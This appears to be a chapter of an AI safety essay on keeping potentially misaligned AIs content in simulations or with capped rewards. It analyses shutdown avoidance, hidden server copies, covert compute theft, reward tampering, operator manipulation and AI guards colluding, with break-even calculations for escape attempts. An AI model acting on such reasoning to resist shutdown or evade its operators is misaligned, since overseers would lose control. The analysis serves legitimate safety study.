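The simulation therefore has to rank above every other plan the AI can think of, including plans its developers have never considered. If the AI could think of a hundred outside plans, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of ranking above the simulation, the chance that the simulation came first would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. Real plans resemble one another, which makes the true chance higher, but a more capable AI would think of more plans and carry them out better. Developers can test some of these rankings by letting the AI choose between the simulation and, say, a different game. They can't safely offer it a real chance to take over a data centre, so they would have to infer how it ranks the most dangerous plans from how it ranks harmless ones.

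### A simulation that pays high reward

The simplest design gives a reward-seeker a simulation in which high reward is easy to get. The developers might reward it for winning a game there, or just for being there. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents, contains a small version. Its agents move around a grid of tiles, and one tile lets an agent alter its sensors so that every later reward reads as the largest number feasible in JavaScript, about 10¹⁶. An agent can't earn anything close to that without the tile, so a reward-maximiser will use it, as it would a delusion box.

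However large the reward is, an agent with no maximum can always gain more. An agent that receives 10¹⁶, for example, could have a reason to move its reward to a program that stores larger numbers. The developers would need to set a maximum and have the simulation provide all of it. If the maximum is 1 a day and the simulation provides 0.95, the agent can still gain the remaining 0.05 by acting outside the simulation. If the simulation provides 1, acting outside can't increase the daily reward, though it might increase the number of days the agent receives it.

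The AI must also accept the simulation's reward as the reward it wants, and the design seems most likely to fail to meet this requirement. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares the AI to a bear that a person trains by handing it fish. The AI presumably can't tamper with its rewards during training, but it may later consider doing so and come to see all its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism. Reinforcement-learning theory assumes that this mechanism lies outside the agent's environment. But for an AI that acts in the real world, the computer that stores the rewards is part of the environment, and the policy with the highest long-term reward is to take control of that computer.

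An AI that cares about the reward recorded on the training computer won't settle for a score in a simulation. If the developers copied the score to that computer, the AI would compare receiving this reward from them with controlling the computer itself. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes an imagined model, Alex, which people train with rewards and then deploy. It argues that once humans start to lose control, Alex is likely to want full control of its environment and especially of its rewards. To dissuade Alex from seeking that control, developers would have to convince it that it already gets as much reward as it would by taking control.

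Developers could try to train the preference directly by giving the AI a choice between the simulation and an outside task and rewarding it for picking the simulation. But the AI might learn to pick the simulation only when someone offers it that choice. Its choices in training would then be weak evidence of what it would do with a plan it had thought of itself.

### A goal that concerns only the simulation

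A developer could avoid the question of what counts as reward by giving the AI a goal that refers only to the states of one simulation. Actions outside the simulation would then matter to the AI only if they changed those states. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worked out a version of this idea in a series of forum posts.

In *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, Armstrong observes that no box in the physical world is perfectly sealed, whereas a model is exactly true of itself. His AI runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose rules it knows completely. It has a model of this whole virtual world, including itself, and considers two hypotheses. H1 is that the model is entirely correct, and H2 is that bits in the virtual world sometimes flip at random. Such flips happen only if the physical world interferes with the program, such as when an operator edits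 the memory or a chip fails.

The developers define a utility u, between 0 and 1, over the states of the virtual world. They also give the AI a button that ends the virtual world, AI included. The AI then maximises

u* = r^T × (u if H1 is true, or 2 if H2 is true)

where T is the step at which it presses the button and r is a discount factor just below 1. If H1 is true, the AI does best by working to raise u. If H2 is true, it gets 2 whatever state the virtual world is in, and it loses least to discounting by pressing the button at once. It therefore works while it trusts its model and shuts down when it becomes suspicious enough.

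A follow-up post, *AIs in virtual worlds discounted mixed utility reward*, shows how developers could set how strongly the AI must suspect interference before it shuts down. Let f(p) = (1 − p)/p. For any two probabilities q < p with f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ, some reward function makes the AI always shut down when it gives interference a probability above p, and never shut down when that probability is below q.

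With γ = 0.9, for instance, developers could give the AI a reward of between 0.97 and 1 for every turn of work, for a discounted total of at most 10, and a reward of 950 for shutting down if the world really is open to interference. If the AI assigns this a probability of 10 per cent, shutting down now is worth 0.1 × 950 = 95 and waiting a turn is worth at most 0.9 × 95 + 0.9 × 10 = 94.5, so it shuts down. At 1 per cent, shutting down is worth 9.5 and continuing to work is worth at least 0.99 × 9.7, or about 9.6, so it keeps working. Between 1 and 10 per cent, it could do either. This range widens as the AI becomes more patient. With γ = 0.99 and the same lower limit, the upper limit rises to about 50 per cent.

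The large reward for shutdown creates another risk. Under Armstrong's definition, the AI can only discover which kind of world it is in. But an AI that learned a rough version of the goal might want to cause interference, which it could do by provoking its operators, because it would then receive a reward of 950 instead of 10.

Armstrong wanted to get useful work from such an AI. Developers could give it a library of possible drugs and a description of a protein, ask which drugs would bind to the protein in the model, then test its top thousand suggestions in a laboratory. The AI would have no reason to trick the people who read its answers, because it wouldn't care about their world. But its answers could still be dangerous. If it had to cure flu in a detailed simulation, it might design a virus that makes people immune and kills them a few years later.

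If an AI had exactly this goal, the second premise would be true almost by definition. But Armstrong's AI responds to the outside world by switching itself off, whereas redirection needs an AI that knows about the outside world and still prefers the simulation. He tried to design an AI that could notice outside influence and ignore it, but records this as an idea that doesn't work. The AI would look for the best action that "machine A" could compute, and know that it was machine A. It wouldn't modify itself, because it might then no longer be machine A. For the same reason, it would try to stop other people from modifying it, and might devote a separate part of itself to manipulating them.

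A goal that is only approximately right may not be safe either. In *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs*, Armstrong considers an AI that cares only about events before a time T, when its operators switch it off and read its output. If it gives even slight weight to what happens after T, it may add something manipulative to the output whenever doing so does not interfere with its main goal. An AI that cared almost entirely about a simulation could likewise act on its slight concern for the outside world whenever this did not interfere with its goals in the simulation.

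Developers could also replace the simulation with a mathematical structure by fixing the rules of a game and asking the AI to find the sequence of moves with the highest score. The answer, like the digits of pi, is as real inside a sandbox as outside it, but finding it still takes physical computers and time.

### An endless supply of novelty

Developers could instead reward an AI for meeting things it can't yet predict, and build a simulation that never runs out of them. This would work only if the AI learned to want surprise, or progress in learning, from any source. Researchers have tried such curiosity rewards for decades, but to make agents explore in the many tasks where random actions would almost never earn the task's own reward.

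The usual curiosity reward is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define it as

r(t) = −log p( φ(x(t+1)) | x(t), a(t) )

Here x(t) is what the agent sees at step t, a(t) is its action, and φ turns a picture into a shorter list of features. A prediction network assigns a probability p to the features that appear next. The reward is 0 when p is 1 and rises as p falls. In practice, Burda and colleagues used the squared distance between the predicted and actual features as the reward.

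They trained agents on this reward alone, without rewarding the game score, in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. With one choice of features, the curious agents scored higher than random agents in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Another agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The agents also tended to stay alive, although nobody penalised dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict. Such an agent avoids death "only if it is boring", where boring means predictable. This gives engagement one precise meaning that doesn't require the machine to feel anything.

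The experiment closest to redirection took place in a maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents without a curiosity reward never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random.

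The television can reward a curious agent indefinitely, because the agent can never learn to predict the next channel. If there are 32 equally likely channels, even an agent that knows everything about the television can only give the next one a probability of 1/32, so each press gives it a reward of −log₂(1/32) = 5. A corridor that it predicts with 99 per cent confidence gives it a reward of about 0.014. As expected, the television drastically slowed the agents' progress towards the goal in OpenAI's experiments. *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards*, which presents this work, describes such an agent as "trapped by its curiosity" and compares it to a gambler at a slot machine. With enough training, however, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

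This "noisy TV" experiment shows that an easily produced stream of inputs can hold a learning agent's attention in a place with little else to do. It is only weak evidence for redirection. The agents stayed at the television because of a flaw in a reward that researchers had designed to make them explore, and *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes the behaviour as reward hacking. The maze offered no way to gain power, so the agents never had to choose between that and the television. They also had no way to get a second television or stop somebody from unplugging the first.

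Researchers treated the agent's attraction to the television as a fault to correct. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber first used prediction errors as rewards in 1991, and the first proposed solution was to reward only errors that shrink over time. OpenAI instead had its agent predict the output of a second neural network that receives the same scene and whose random settings never change. The same scene always produces the same output, which the agent can learn to predict, so OpenAI called the method immune to noisy televisions. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested the method with an agent that carries its television around, and the highest curiosity rewards still came mainly from watching the television.

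*Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes an agent that remembers what it has seen and gets a reward only for sights that would take many steps to reach from those in its memory. Once it has seen every channel on a television, it has to go elsewhere for more reward, whatever order the channels appear in. An agent with an older kind of curiosity spent its time in a maze firing a laser-like gadget at the walls, because it was rewarded for results it couldn't predict.

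*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) returns to rewarding progress. The agent's reward is its model's expected prediction error before the latest update minus the error after it, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each update halves the agent's error in a room, until the error reaches 1/1024 of its starting value and can fall no further. The agent gets a reward of log 2 ten times and then nothing. Watching the television never improves the model, so the agent gets no reward for it from the start, apart from chance fluctuations. In a test with images of handwritten digits, the reward for both predictable and random changes fell to zero after about 150 steps. This took about 400 steps with the method from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, which subtracts an estimate of the noise that no agent could learn to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* nevertheless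 describes exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

These improvements make redirection harder. Random noise takes almost no computation to generate, but it occupies only an agent with a crude form of curiosity. An agent rewarded for learning will leave a simulation once it has nothing left to learn there. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, one of the hardest Atari games, the curiosity reward of Hou and colleagues' agent dwindled as the agent ran out of places to explore, then jumped when it entered a new region. To keep such an agent in a simulation, a developer would have to keep adding regions where it could learn faster than anywhere outside.

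An internal environment may satisfy a curious agent for a while. Experiments in the physical world are slow, whereas a simulation can return a result in a fraction of a second, and mathematics or games against improving opponents might supply new problems for a very long time. But the agent, like Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, might still be curious about the world outside.

### Whether the AI knows that its environment is simulated

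Developers also have to decide whether to tell the AI that its environment is simulated. Deception could extend redirection to an AI that values real things, but only for as long as the AI's suspicion stays below the level at which it would try to leave. Suppose an AI wants real tomatoes and harvests 100 a day in a simulated greenhouse. It assigns a probability s to the greenhouse being simulated and the harvest worthless. If it tries to leave, it gives up the harvest but, if the greenhouse is simulated, gains an average of 20 real tomatoes a day. Staying is worth 100 × (1 − s) and trying to leave is worth 20 × s, so the AI will try to leave once s exceeds about 83 per cent. If it expects an average of 10,000 tomatoes a day from outside instead, it will try once s exceeds about 1 per cent.

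A capable AI could test whether its surroundings are simulated. Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, has argued that such tests would defeat a related plan, in which developers move an AI through ever larger simulations so that it can't be sure when it has reached the real world. A short version of the argument appears in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* from If Anyone Builds It, an online supplement to a book. The real world is the first place large enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. If a very capable AI traded on the stock market, a billion human-level trades might follow in response, which operators would struggle to fake. Current models can often tell when somebody is testing them, according to the same page.

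Redirection by deception requires the AI to make the opposite mistake and take a simulation for the real world. The same clues would be evidence against that belief. For example, an AI in a simulated greenhouse could consider what kind of machine could run its mind and find nothing in its world big enough to do so.

Developers could respond by limiting what the AI knows. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, a forum post about testing whether AIs are altruistic, proposes simulated societies whose members never realise they live in a simulation and probably lack the concepts to suspect it. *We should train frontier AIs on a synthetic world, not ours* discusses the objection that an AI would notice gaps. For instance, an AI that knew all of physics except relativity would keep meeting contradictions until it worked out the missing theory. The post replies that this objection applies to a copy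 of our world with a few facts removed, which it doesn't propose.

A consistent invented world would contain fewer such gaps. But an AI that knew nothing about our world could do little work in it, and every real problem developers gave the AI would contain information about the world the problem came from. Developers could more easily keep an AI ignorant of our world during a temporary test than in an environment it occupied permanently.

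If the AI has interests, deceiving it also raises an ethical objection, even if the AI never suffers. Someone in Nozick's experience machine might believe they are raising a family, and many people would say that this person's life is going badly in a way they can't notice. An AI that cares about real plants and spends its existence on simulated ones would be in a similar position, and its developers would have put it there without its agreement. Someone who thinks only experiences matter will find less wrong with this, provided the AI's experiences, if it has any, are good. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* describes societies in which human-level agents compete to survive, so their experiences might not be good. Deception also has a practical drawback, because an AI that uncovers it has reason to distrust any honest offer its developers make later.

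Telling the AI the truth means nobody has to keep it fooled, and it avoids the objection to deceiving it, though some people might still object to creating a mind that is content with so little. An informed AI has to want the simulation while knowing what it is. A reward-seeker might, since a reward from a game could be worth as much to it as any other. Armstrong's AI would not stay, because a message from its operators is an outside influence that its model can't explain, which would give it a reason to shut down. A curious AI would learn that there is a large unexplored world outside the simulation. The best candidates are therefore AIs that want either a capped reward or some particular simulated thing for its own sake. Such an AI would also know that its simulation runs on physical computers, which need electricity and which people can switch off.

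## Whether a satisfied AI still has reasons to acquire resources

Suppose developers have made the first two premises of the redirection argument true. Their AI tends a simulated garden, gets the highest reward available there, and prefers the garden to anything it could enjoy outside. The third premise is that enjoying the garden gives the AI no strong reason to acquire outside resources. The main objection to redirection is that an AI that loves its simulation will want it to continue.

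A satisfied AI could still use money, computing power and influence to stop its operators from shutting the garden down, to keep the garden running after its hardware would otherwise have failed, to run a larger or faster garden, or to become more certain that nothing will interrupt it.

### What the AI gains by preventing shutdown

Let the garden pay a reward r of 1 at every step. The AI's discount factor is γ, and at each step there is a probability h that the operators will switch the garden off for good, after which the AI gets nothing. If it stays, it gets its reward now and, with probability 1 − h, has the same prospects one step later, which it values γ times as much. The value V of staying is therefore given by

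V = r + γ(1 − h)V

which means that

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

For a patient AI with γ = 0.999 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, staying is worth about 91. If the AI moved the garden to servers that the operators couldn't reach, cutting the chance of shutdown to 0.01 per cent per step, the garden would be worth about 909. Suppose the AI can try this once, and the operators will delete it if it fails. If the probability of success is p, the attempt is worth 909p, which exceeds 91 when p is above 91/909, or about 10 per cent. This threshold is the AI's *break-even probability*, above which trying to take control is worth more to the AI than staying.

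An impatient AI with γ = 0.9 values the garden at about 9.2 if it stays and about 10.0 if the attempt succeeds, so the attempt needs about a 92 per cent chance of success to break even. The AI loses little from a shutdown that is on average a hundred steps away, because it gives almost no weight to rewards that far off.

The size of the reward makes no difference to either result. If h₀ is the present chance of shutdown and h₁ is the chance after a successful attempt, the break-even probability is

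p* = (1 − γ(1 − h₁)) / (1 − γ(1 − h₀))

which doesn't contain r, so capping the reward per step would not by itself deter the AI.

When h is small, 1 − γ(1 − h) is close to (1 − γ) + h, so discounting acts like an extra chance of shutdown. The impatient AI acts as if each step already had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, so another 1 per cent from the operators hardly matters. The patient AI's discount is equivalent to a chance of only 0.1 per cent, much less than the operators' 1 per cent. Operators could therefore deter the patient AI by making the garden safer. If the chance of shutdown were only 0.02 per cent, staying would be worth about 833, and the patient AI's break-even probability would also be about 92 per cent.

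The table below shows break-even probabilities for an attempt that, if successful, gives the AI a reward of 1 per step with a 0.01 per cent chance of shutdown.

| What the AI has if it stays | Patient AI (γ = 0.999) | Impatient AI (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No simulation: reward of 0.2 per step, 1% chance of shutdown | 2% | 18% |
| Simulation: reward of 1 per step, 1% chance of shutdown | 10% | 92% |
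| Simulation: reward of 1 per step, 0.02% chance of shutdown | 92% | 99.9% |

In these examples, the simulation multiplies the break-even probability by five because it gives the AI five times as much to lose. This helps, but a patient AI would still gain from an attempt with a one-in-eight chance of working.

Making the garden safer restricts the operators, since h is the chance that they will use their off switch. They could instead promise to use the switch only to pause the garden and later restart it from where it stopped. An AI that counts only steps in the garden, not the time between them, would expect to lose nothing from a pause if it believed the promise.

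### What the example leaves out

The calculation treats the attempt as instantaneous. If the AI earns nothing during the attempt, impatience restrains it even more. For the impatient AI, giving up one step of reward reduces the value of a guaranteed success to 0.9 × 10.0 = 9.0, less than the 9.2 it gets by staying. The patient AI would give up as many as 2,300 steps of reward for a guaranteed success.

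The calculation also assumes a single all-or-nothing gamble, while a real AI could take many small steps, such as hiding a spare copy of the garden on a rented server. Suppose one such step would cut the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, but the operators would delete the AI if they found out. The patient AI would gain from taking the step if its chance of escaping notice were above 91 per cent. An AI that would never attempt a coup might therefore still steal a little computing power when it was unlikely to be caught.

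The AI might lose less from a failed attempt than in the calculation. If the operators responded by moving it to a garden worth half as much, the patient AI's break-even probability would fall from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. A successful attempt might also protect the AI less, because people would resist and other AIs might compete for the same servers. If success reduced the chance of shutdown only to 0.5 per cent per step, the break-even probability would rise to about 55 per cent.

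The AI might also care about something besides its garden. If it mildly disliked deceiving people, it might deceive them to gain 818 units of reward but not to gain 0.8, so a low cap on reward could restrain it. Risk aversion also helps. If the patient AI valued its total reward by the square root, so that four times as much reward was worth only twice as much to it, its break-even probability would rise from 10 per cent to about 32 per cent.

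All these figures depend on the AI's own estimates, which its operators may not know. An overconfident AI could attempt a takeover that has almost no chance of succeeding and do a lot of damage before failing.

### Running longer, larger or faster

The garden could also end because its server wears out. Suppose the server will last 1,000 steps and nobody will switch it off before then. For the patient AI, staying is worth (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) / 0.001, or about 632. New hardware that lasted 10,000 steps would raise this to almost 1,000. Further extensions would add almost nothing, because the most this AI can get from a reward of 1 per step is 1 / (1 − γ) = 1,000. The impatient AI would gain practically nothing from the new hardware.

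Operators could remove this motive cheaply by promising to replace the server. But an AI that doesn't discount the future is harder to satisfy, because ten times as many steps are always worth ten times as much to it.

An AI can also get more steps by running faster. If the operators are equally likely to switch the garden off in any given hour, a garden that runs 100 times as fast has about a hundredth of the chance of shutdown per step. For a patient AI that counts its reward and discounting in simulated steps, this raises the garden's value from 91 to 909, as much as moving to safer servers does. Doubling the speed would raise it to 167. The AI would therefore have a use for faster computers, and for money to buy them, even if it didn't want to evade its operators. Developers could avoid this by capping the reward per hour of real time instead of per simulated step.

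A larger garden is worth more to the AI only if its reward grows with the garden's size, and capping the reward can prevent that. But the AI might also value the rewards that copies of itself receive. Two copies with capped rewards together receive twice as much as one, so such an AI would have reason to fill every available computer with copies. Bostrom lists creating more simulated lives and civilizations among the uses a superintelligence could have for more computing power.

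A single cap on the total lifetime reward of all copies would limit all of these motives. Suppose an AI gains nothing from reward beyond a total of 50. It will want to last about 50 steps, and if the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, it has roughly a 60 per cent chance of doing so. Until then, it has a reason to prevent shutdown. Afterwards, it has no use for more time, speed or copies, but it may still want to make sure that it has really received its 50.

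### Infrastructure profusion

The AI may never finish checking, and in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the resulting danger *infrastructure profusion*. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant pages for an online reading group, defines it as a failure in which an AI pursuing some goal redirects most resources to infrastructure at people's expense. Bostrom's examples include a version of his paperclip checker and an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. The answer is yes or no, but more computers would improve the AI's chance of finding it.

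For an AI in a simulated garden, the corresponding infrastructure would be guards, spare power stations and backup servers. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the AI researcher Michael Cohen gives the example of an AI that already gets the maximum reward but might lose it if a comet hit the Earth. If a defence system would reduce the chance of losing the reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the AI would build it, because doing so slightly increases its expected reward. People feel that spending a lot of energy on such a small gain is wasteful, but Cohen says it's unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent.

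Such a small gain can motivate an AI only if pursuing it is almost free of risk. The comet defence increases the AI's expected reward by about nine parts in ten million, so the AI wouldn't build it if doing so raised the chance of losing everything by more than about one in a million. As long as people could still defeat the AI, fighting them would be far riskier than that. Cohen himself says that an agent almost certain of maximal reward forever has less reason to try new things, in case they go wrong. A secure simulation should therefore deter an AI of moderate ability, but not one so capable that it could take what it wanted with almost no risk.

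Developers could tell the AI to stop once it is certain enough. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* suggests a level such as 95 per cent, but notes that Bostrom considered similar limits and thought the AI would still be extremely difficult to constrain. In the garden, a limit could create the motive it was supposed to remove. Suppose the AI wants to be 95 per cent certain that the garden will last 1,000 steps. If the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, the garden has less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting that long, so the AI has to make its operators less likely to shut it down. It can be satisfied without doing so only if they have already reduced the chance to about 0.005 per cent per step.

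Discounting has a strong effect in the garden but not in Bostrom's example of the space probe, where it shrinks the reward given up as well as the reward gained. The delay between giving up reward and receiving the benefit is what matters. Suppose an AI can give up 1 unit of reward to launch a probe 1,000 steps from now, and the probe will bring back 2 units ten steps after the launch. At launch, the impatient AI values those 2 units at 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so it will not launch the probe. The patient AI values them at about 1.98, so it will. The 1,000 steps before the launch do not affect either decision.

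An AI that tries to escape its operators risks its current reward for safety that mostly benefits it much later, so discounting future reward strongly discourages the attempt. Discounting would do less to prevent a quick theft that benefits the AI soon afterward. Bostrom also accepts that a very high discount rate could make an agent unwilling to invest in new technology, and his argument for self-preservation begins with an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future.

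### Agents that take control of their reward

Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave the best-known version of the objection in a 2022 paper, *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. The paper expands on the worry in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) that an agent could take over the world to secure maximal reward for itself.

The paper describes a hypothetical magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the AI has seen so far. Under the *distal* hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box, and under the *proximal* hypothesis, its reward is the number that reaches the camera. The AI can test them by holding a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the sheet,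 so the AI concludes that it should control what the camera sees and prevent anyone from ever interfering.

*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay in which Cohen defends the paper, restates its six assumptions. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including where its reward comes from.
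2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and plans rationally in the light of them.
3. It isn't so strongly biased towards the distal hypothesis that it dismisses the proximal one from the start.
4. It can test the two hypotheses at little cost.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical argument that an achievement is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
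6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it's possible to win.

Under the fifth and sixth assumptions, an agent with enough options could probably take permanent control of its reward, and people who tried to stop it would probably lose. The agent would then spend all the energy it could get on protecting that reward. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, it would outcompete people for energy and leave none for purposes like farming.

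The first four assumptions explain how an AI comes to wirehead, and redirection doesn't try to prevent wireheading. But an AI would have a reason to protect its reward signal even if its developers had set the signal to the maximum. An interviewer on Hear This Idea makes a similar point by asking how much of the argument depends on the difference between the two hypotheses, and how much on the risk that somebody might interfere. Cohen agrees that even an AI devoted to the number on the box might seek power to make sure that everything went well.

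However, he also says a takeover could be self-defeating if the AI's reward depends on how satisfied a particular person is and the AI accepts the distal hypothesis, because the person would hate the takeover. Developers could try to build something similar into a simulation, for example by giving the garden AI a desire for visits from people who come freely and could stop coming. It would have less reason to seize power if doing so would spoil the visits. But the developers would have to make it care about the visitors' actual freedom, which is harder than making it care about a score.

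Redirection designers could also try to make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the AI to take seriously. Cohen thinks this might happen to an agent that has only ever seen chessboards. It can explain its rewards by supposing that the world is a chessboard and that winning is rewarded, which is much simpler than supposing that a computer on a planet keeps the score. An AI that had only ever lived in a garden might likewise never think about servers. But an AI that does useful work in the real world already has to understand computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity to its picture of the world. Developers who tell the AI that its garden is a simulation effectively give it the hypothesis.

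Designers could also stop the AI from testing the hypotheses by no longer letting it see its reward and making sure it knows this. In the essay, Cohen concludes that such an agent would act on both hypotheses at once, in proportion to how likely it thought each was. It would improve the world to raise the number on the box, and also put a 1 in front of the camera and spend vast resources guarding it.

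The assumption about rational planning does not hold for a *pessimistic* agent. Cohen designed one that considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst. This seems well suited to redirection, because staying in a familiar garden is usually a safe plan. Suppose the patient AI's plausible models put its chance of escaping anywhere between 5 and 50 per cent. An ordinary agent that averaged them would get about 27 per cent, well above its break-even probability of 10 per cent, and would try to escape. The pessimistic agent would value the attempt at 0.05 × 909, or about 45, and choose to stay, since staying is worth 91. But it would also judge staying by the worst plausible model. If that model gave a 5 per cent chance of shutdown per step, staying would be worth only about 20, and the agent would try to escape. To prevent this, its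 operators would need to give it no plausible reason to expect that they would shut it down.

Operators could set other AIs to guard the AI and keep it from winning. Cohen argues that this fails if the guards want the same kind of thing as the AI they guard. A very capable AI could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally powerful AIs needn't fight either, since one system of comet defences would protect both their rewards. The same would apply to a data centre full of redirected AIs that all want the electricity to stay on. Guards that also valued honesty or human welfare might refuse the offer, but operators would then depend on those values rather than on the simulations.

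Turner's argument against automatic reward-seeking most directly threatens the assumption about forming hypotheses. Cohen replies by describing an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what earns points in each new game and then pursue it, which he regards as trying to get reward. The example shows that such an agent must treat some of its observations as evidence about its goal, but not that it would sacrifice everything else to control those observations once the games were over. If Turner is right, the AI may never try to take control of its reward, but a simulation that offers only reward won't attract it either.

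In his essay, Cohen estimates a 10 per cent chance that every dangerously capable agent built by people who ignore the argument would happen to break at least one of its assumptions. He calls all his estimates optimistic. They are personal guesses, and this one doesn't cover developers who break an assumption on purpose.

### Short horizons, later copies and single episodes

Defenders of redirection can best reply by pointing to an AI that cares only about the near future. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently myopic agent wouldn't behave as his paper describes. Experiments would take up a larger share of the time it cares about, which undermines the assumption that the agent loses little by experimenting, and long projects would bring rewards too late to matter to it. He told Hear This Idea that he has a hard time imagining an agent that optimizes its reward over the next hour taking over the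 world, because that is hard to do in an hour.

A fixed horizon has much the same effect as discounting. Suppose an AI doesn't discount but cares only about the next 20 steps. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, staying in the garden is worth about 18.2. Cutting that chance to 0.01 per cent would raise the value to about 19.98, so an attempt to do so breaks even at about a 91 per cent chance of success. If the attempt meant giving up two steps of reward, it wouldn't be worth making even if it were certain to work.

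A short horizon discourages the AI from investing in the distant future, but the simulation is still useful because it discourages the AI from seizing a better reward in the near term. If the same AI got only 0.2 a step for its ordinary work, an attempt to get the full reward of 1 a step would break even at about an 18 per cent chance of success.

An AI with a limited horizon may still have reason to acquire resources if it can postpone the signal that ends that horizon. Cohen gives the example of an AI that wants as much reward as possible before an hour-long timer runs out, and that can break the clock in an hour and a half. If its horizon ends at the timer's signal rather than after sixty minutes of real time, the AI might use the extra half-hour to make sure the signal never comes. Suppose a successful attempt in the garden would also block the signal that ends the AI's 20 steps. The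 garden would then last until someone shut it down, after 10,000 steps on average, and the AI's break-even probability would fall from 91 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Developers would need to define the end by something the AI can't postpone, such as a count of 20 steps from the start.

Defenders might add that the AI need not care about later copies of itself. Bostrom notes that software agents can easily duplicate themselves, so they may not value the survival of any particular copy. But indifference to later copies has mixed effects. The benefit is that it removes a reason to build up resources for future runs of the garden, or to leave behind programs that protect those runs. Cohen's essay warns of such programs. An AI that plans as if nobody could press its off switch wouldn't resist the switch, but it might already have launched a "helper agent" that carried on after the operators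 pressed it.

However, an AI that cares only about its present run loses everything it values when that run ends, so it has a stronger reason to keep the run going than an AI that also values later copies. The latter might accept a shutdown if it trusted the operators to start another copy in the same garden. Indifference to copies is therefore safer when the AI also has no wish to extend its run.

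A goal confined to the present episode would meet both conditions. An *episode* is a stretch of activity that ends when the environment resets. Cohen's *boxed myopic* design gives such a goal to an AI sealed in a room with a human operator. The AI can only display text to the operator, who asks questions and rewards good answers. The episode ends before the operator opens the door, or earlier if sensors detect the seal failing. Because the AI cares only about reward in the current episode, it gains nothing from what the operator does after leaving. *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* says that such a room might make it possible to prove that the AI can't interfere with its reward, in which case the fifth assumption would not hold.

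The AI could still learn from all its earlier episodes, because how much it remembers is separate from how far ahead it seeks reward. It could also flatter or manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards. Cohen regards this as bad but limited, because the harm would be confined to the operator's mind. The room also makes the AI less useful, since it can help only through what one person understands.

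A redirection design could use the same kind of episode without an operator. It would give the AI a fresh garden every day and make it want only that day's reward. The AI would then have no use for next year's electricity and, even if highly capable, little reason to take over a power station. But its goal would have to be confined to the episode very precisely. Suppose the AI with the 20-step horizon gave each later step just 1 per cent of the weight it gave to steps within the episode, and a successful escape would let it keep its garden after the episode ended. There would be so many later steps that the AI's break-even probability would fall from 91 per cent to about 16 per cent.

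## Satisfying an AI's cheap preferences

Satiation gives an AI something it wants that takes its developers few resources to provide, while the AI continues its ordinary work, such as writing software or doing research. An AI living in a simulated garden would do no useful work for its developers. If the AI wants high scores, its developers guarantee it a score close to the maximum on every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. It then has little to gain by seizing the system that produces the scores.

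Satisfying an AI's unintended preferences can work only for *cheaply satisfied preferences*, which developers can meet at little cost and without giving up control, and not for *ambitious preferences*, which take large-scale or long-lasting power to satisfy.

### Bostrom's reward tokens

Bostrom described a forerunner of satiation in *Superintelligence*, as one of what he called incentive methods. A commenter on *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that these methods change which actions achieve the AI's goal without changing the goal itself. Shareholders do much the same when they pay managers in company shares.

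Bostrom saw a difficulty in offering money or power to an AI whose wants are unknown. Such an AI might take extreme risks for a small chance of controlling a large share of the universe, and developers might have to offer it a lot to outweigh that chance. He thought it might be better for developers to choose what the AI wants as well as what they offer it. For example, its final goal could be that nobody ever presses a certain red button, which wouldn't need to do anything. The AI would only have to believe that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it serves its developers than if it rebels.

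In a refined version, the AI wants *cryptographic reward tokens*. Developers generate these secret numbers before building the AI, and the numbers work as keys to ciphers in its motivation system. The developers hand over the keys at a steady rate while the AI cooperates, and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. The AI can't make up the keys itself, whereas it could set a reward counter under its control to any value.

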